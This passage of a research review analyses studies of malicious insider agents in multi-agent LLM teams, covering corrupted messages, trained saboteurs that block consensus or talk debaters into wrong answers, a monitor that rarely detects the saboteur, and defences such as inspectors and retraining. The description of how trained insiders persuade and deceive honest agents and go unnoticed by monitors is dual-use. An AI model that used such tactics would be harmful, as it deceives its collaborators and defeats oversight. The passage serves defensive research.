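For programming tasks, Huang and colleagues also varied how many of the faulty agent's messages contained errors, with a fifth of the lines wrong in each corrupted message. The average score was 64.7 without errors, 60.6 when 20% of the messages were corrupted, 52.9 at 40%, 47.5 at 60% and 39.1 at 100%. The score fell roughly in proportion to the share of messages corrupted. The teams had two to five agents, one of them faulty, so corrupting 20% of that agent's messages gives an effective faulty share of 4% to 10%. This lowered the average score by about 4 points.

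They conclude that the number of corrupted messages matters more than the number of errors in each one, but their data only partly support this. Corrupting a fifth of the lines in 40% of the messages gave almost the same score as corrupting two fifths of the lines in 20% of them (52.9 and 53.1). With 50% more errors in total, spreading them over more messages did more damage (a score of 47.5, against 53.8 when they were concentrated in fewer), possibly because a message full of mistakes makes the other agents ask for a correction.

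New instructions can undo much of the harm without retraining. Huang and colleagues told every agent to challenge the others' work and added an inspector that reviewed and corrected all messages. In a programming team with a linear structure, these defenses raised the score from 43.3 to 75.0 when a prompt was faulty and from 40.9 to 73.8 when messages were corrupted, close to the clean score of 76.2. The researchers did not train an attacker to get past the inspector.

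### An insider that tries to prevent agreement

In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to stop its teammates from agreeing, which makes it a harsher adversary than an agent that makes mistakes. Three honest agents and one insider each start with a random whole number from 0 to 20. In each round, every agent sends a short message and chooses a new number. The honest agents succeed if all three choose the same number within ten rounds, whatever the insider chooses.

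The honest agents ran on GPT-4o, with prompts that made them stubborn, suggestible or neutral. Training the attacker against them directly would have been slow and expensive, so Sun and colleagues recorded 1,000 games and trained a small network to predict each agent's next move. The attacker practised against these predictions and earned a reward for every round in which the honest agents disagreed. It learned only which number to choose, and a fixed template turned the number into a message.

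The agents played 50 games with each of ten mixtures of personalities. The honest agents agreed in 95% of games when a neutral agent replaced the insider, in 86% when the insider was given a malicious prompt but no training, and in 83% with the trained insider.

These results don't show that training helped. With 500 games per condition, a 95% interval for the difference between the two attackers is roughly 3 points plus or minus 4.5. The prompted attacker did more damage in five of the ten mixtures and the trained attacker in the other five. When two honest agents were stubborn and the third was neutral, agreement even rose, from 82% to 92% with the prompted attacker and to 96% with the trained one.

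### When the attacker also learns what to write

Some of the same researchers obtained a much larger effect later in 2026, in *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They used the same game with one stubborn, one suggestible and one neutral agent, all running on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. The insider ran on the smaller Qwen3-4B. Their learned model of the honest agents is itself a language model, so it predicts what the agents will write as well as where they will move. From the second round on, its predictions matched the agents' recorded choices 71.5% of the time. When the real agents were run again, they matched their own recorded choices 73.0% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

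The insider first learned from examples of malicious replies, then trained with reinforcement learning against three copies of the learned model. The table shows how often the real honest agents agreed, over 1,000 games per condition.

| Insider | Games that end in agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 45.8% |
| Malicious prompt | 32.4% |
| Fine-tuned on malicious replies | 32.5% |
| Random number each round | 30.4% |
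| Always the end of the line farthest from the others | 24.4% |
| Trained to choose numbers, with another model writing the messages | 23.2% |
| Trained to choose numbers and write messages | 14.0% |

The prompted insider did no more damage than one that picked numbers at random, and less than one that followed a simple rule, so a prompted attacker is a weak baseline. The rate of agreement with the best insider was less than half the rate with the prompted one. The last two rows suggest that learning what to write accounted for much of this drop.

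Ju and colleagues could not apply one of the defences they tested to the clean games, which suggests that those games had only three agents. If so, these figures do not reflect the loss of a helper. A random fourth agent alone accounts for about half of the drop from 45.8% to 14.0%.

The GPT-4o agents agreed in 95% of their clean games and the Qwen agents in fewer than half of theirs, so the size of the drop can't be compared between the two papers. All 1,000 games also involve a single trained insider.

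Trimming, the standard filter in consensus learning, helped only partly here, even though it also hid the messages that came with the discarded numbers. It raised agreement from 30.4% to 66.1% with a random insider, but only from 14.0% to 23.3% with the trained insider.

### Talking a team out of the right answer

Ju and colleagues also tested debates about multiple-choice exam questions. Three honest agents and one insider, which has to promote a particular wrong answer, exchange arguments for three rounds. The honest agents then submit their final answers. Across 400 questions, each debated three times, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 68.9% to 25.4%.

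A malicious prompt accounts for little of this drop. The untrained insider lowered accuracy to 61.0%, and training lowered it to 31.9%. The last 6.5 points of the drop came from planning, in which the insider drafted eight messages and used its model of the honest agents to pick the one most likely to work. Training mostly used that model, but also about 2,900 debates with the real agents. The strongest attacker from earlier work, which had learned to persuade a single listener, lowered accuracy to 42.8%.

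An agent that can check a message may still not check it. In one debate, an honest agent correctly answered that 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 10, but changed its answer to 12 after the insider claimed that was the sum.

A monitor that read the whole debate to find the saboteur identified it in only 13% of the attacked debates. In debates without an attack, it accused an innocent agent 20.5% of the time. The monitor ran on the same model as the honest agents, so the same arguments may have misled it, and a stronger model might do better.

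In all these debates, 25% of the agents were malicious. In the number game, Ju and colleagues report that the attack still worked with four to eight honest agents, or malicious shares of 20% to 11%. The insider did the most damage when it could reach every honest agent. It had no effect when it could reach only one, either at the end of a line or behind a stubborn agent at the centre of a star.

### Retraining the honest agents

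As a defence, Ju and colleagues also retrained the honest agents. They recorded situations in which an earlier version of the insider was at work and generated several replies to each. They then trained the honest model to prefer replies that kept the answer the same agent had given when nobody was attacking. The resulting accuracies fill all four cells of the two-by-two test:

| | Insider absent | Insider present |
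|---|---|---|
| Original honest agents | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Retrained honest agents | 71.3% | 68.8% |

Retraining raised the agents' accuracy by 43.4 points under attack and by 2.4 points without the insider, so learning to resist the attack did not make their answers worse on these questions. They also resisted the strongest earlier attacker, with an accuracy of 68.1%.

This is evidence about learning when researchers know which situations are attacks and which replies to reward. Agents that learn only from the team's results would have to work this out for themselves. Ju and colleagues also did not train a new insider against the retrained agents, a test that the retrained runner of Gleave and colleagues failed.

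### A hundred manipulators among 250 agents

In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) had both sides keep learning. On a simplified map of New York, 150 Blue agents try to reach their destinations, while 100 Red agents, who look like everyone else, try to talk them into going past billboards. All the agents start as the same model, Qwen3-4B.

After each simulation, Sinha and colleagues sort the recorded behaviour into desirable and undesirable examples. A larger model adds more, for a total of 5,100. The next policy learns from these by Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which gives each response y to a situation x the score

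r = β log [π_new(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π_ref is a fixed reference policy and β is a constant. Training raises the score of desirable responses and lowers that of undesirable ones, which makes the desirable ones more likely. Blue and Red agents train separately, each group for its own goal. The results cover ten simulations, one with the base policy and nine, numbered 2 to 10, with retrained policies.

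The main measures are:

- task success, the share of Blue agents that reach their destination
- susceptibility, the share of Blue agents that visit a billboard at any point
- resistance, the share of Red suggestions to visit a billboard that Blue agents do not follow
- trust, the share of helpful suggestions from other Blue agents that they do follow

| | Base policy | Generation 8 | Generation 10 | Average of generations 2 to 10 |
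|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 46.0% | 44.7% | 57.3% | 48.0% |
| Susceptibility | 76.0% | 70.7% | 76.0% | 77.9% |
| Resistance | 93.5% | 93.9% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Trust | 11.8% | 16.9% | 16.5% | 14.6% |

The abstract reports a task success of 57.3% together with a susceptibility of 70.7%, but these figures come from different generations. In generation 10, 17 more Blue agents arrived than with the base policy, and 16 of them passed a billboard. In generation 8, fewer agents visited a billboard, but slightly fewer arrived.

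Even these gains may be partly due to chance. With 150 agents, the difference between 46.0% and 57.3% is about two standard errors, and generation 10 was the best of the nine retrained generations. Averaged over all nine, task success rose by only 2 points and susceptibility got slightly worse. Trust changed most consistently and was higher in every retrained generation than in the base policy.

The high resistance is less impressive because Blue agents ignored most suggestions, including helpful ones. At first they followed 6.5% of the harmful suggestions and 11.8% of the helpful ones. By generation 10, they had become somewhat better at telling the two apart, following 7.3% of the harmful suggestions and 16.5% of the helpful ones.

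Agents reject more than 90% of harmful suggestions, yet they still pass a billboard three quarters of the time. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to persuasion that builds up over several meetings. Susceptibility was 56.6% among agents with a single Red contact and 94.8% among those with several. But a longer trip brings both more contacts and more chances to pass a billboard by accident. Agents that visited a billboard reached their first one after about two steps on average, which leaves little time for gradual persuasion.

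A run without Red agents would show how many billboards lie on ordinary routes. The published comparison is with the base policy, which also faced 100 Red agents, not with Blue agents retrained without them. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that some of the change may also come from the examples the larger model added.

Because Red agents learn too, steady susceptibility could mean that neither side improved or that both did. Testing generation-10 Blue agents against the original Red agents would help distinguish these cases.

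Because 40% of the agents are malicious, the results are also a poor guide to small minorities. A Blue agent that meets five others at random has about an 8% chance of meeting no Red agent. With a malicious share of 1%, that chance would be about 95%. Most trips would then contain no manipulation, so the Blue agents would have far fewer examples of it to learn from. They might get better at cooperating because most advice was honest, or they might never learn to recognise the rare manipulator.
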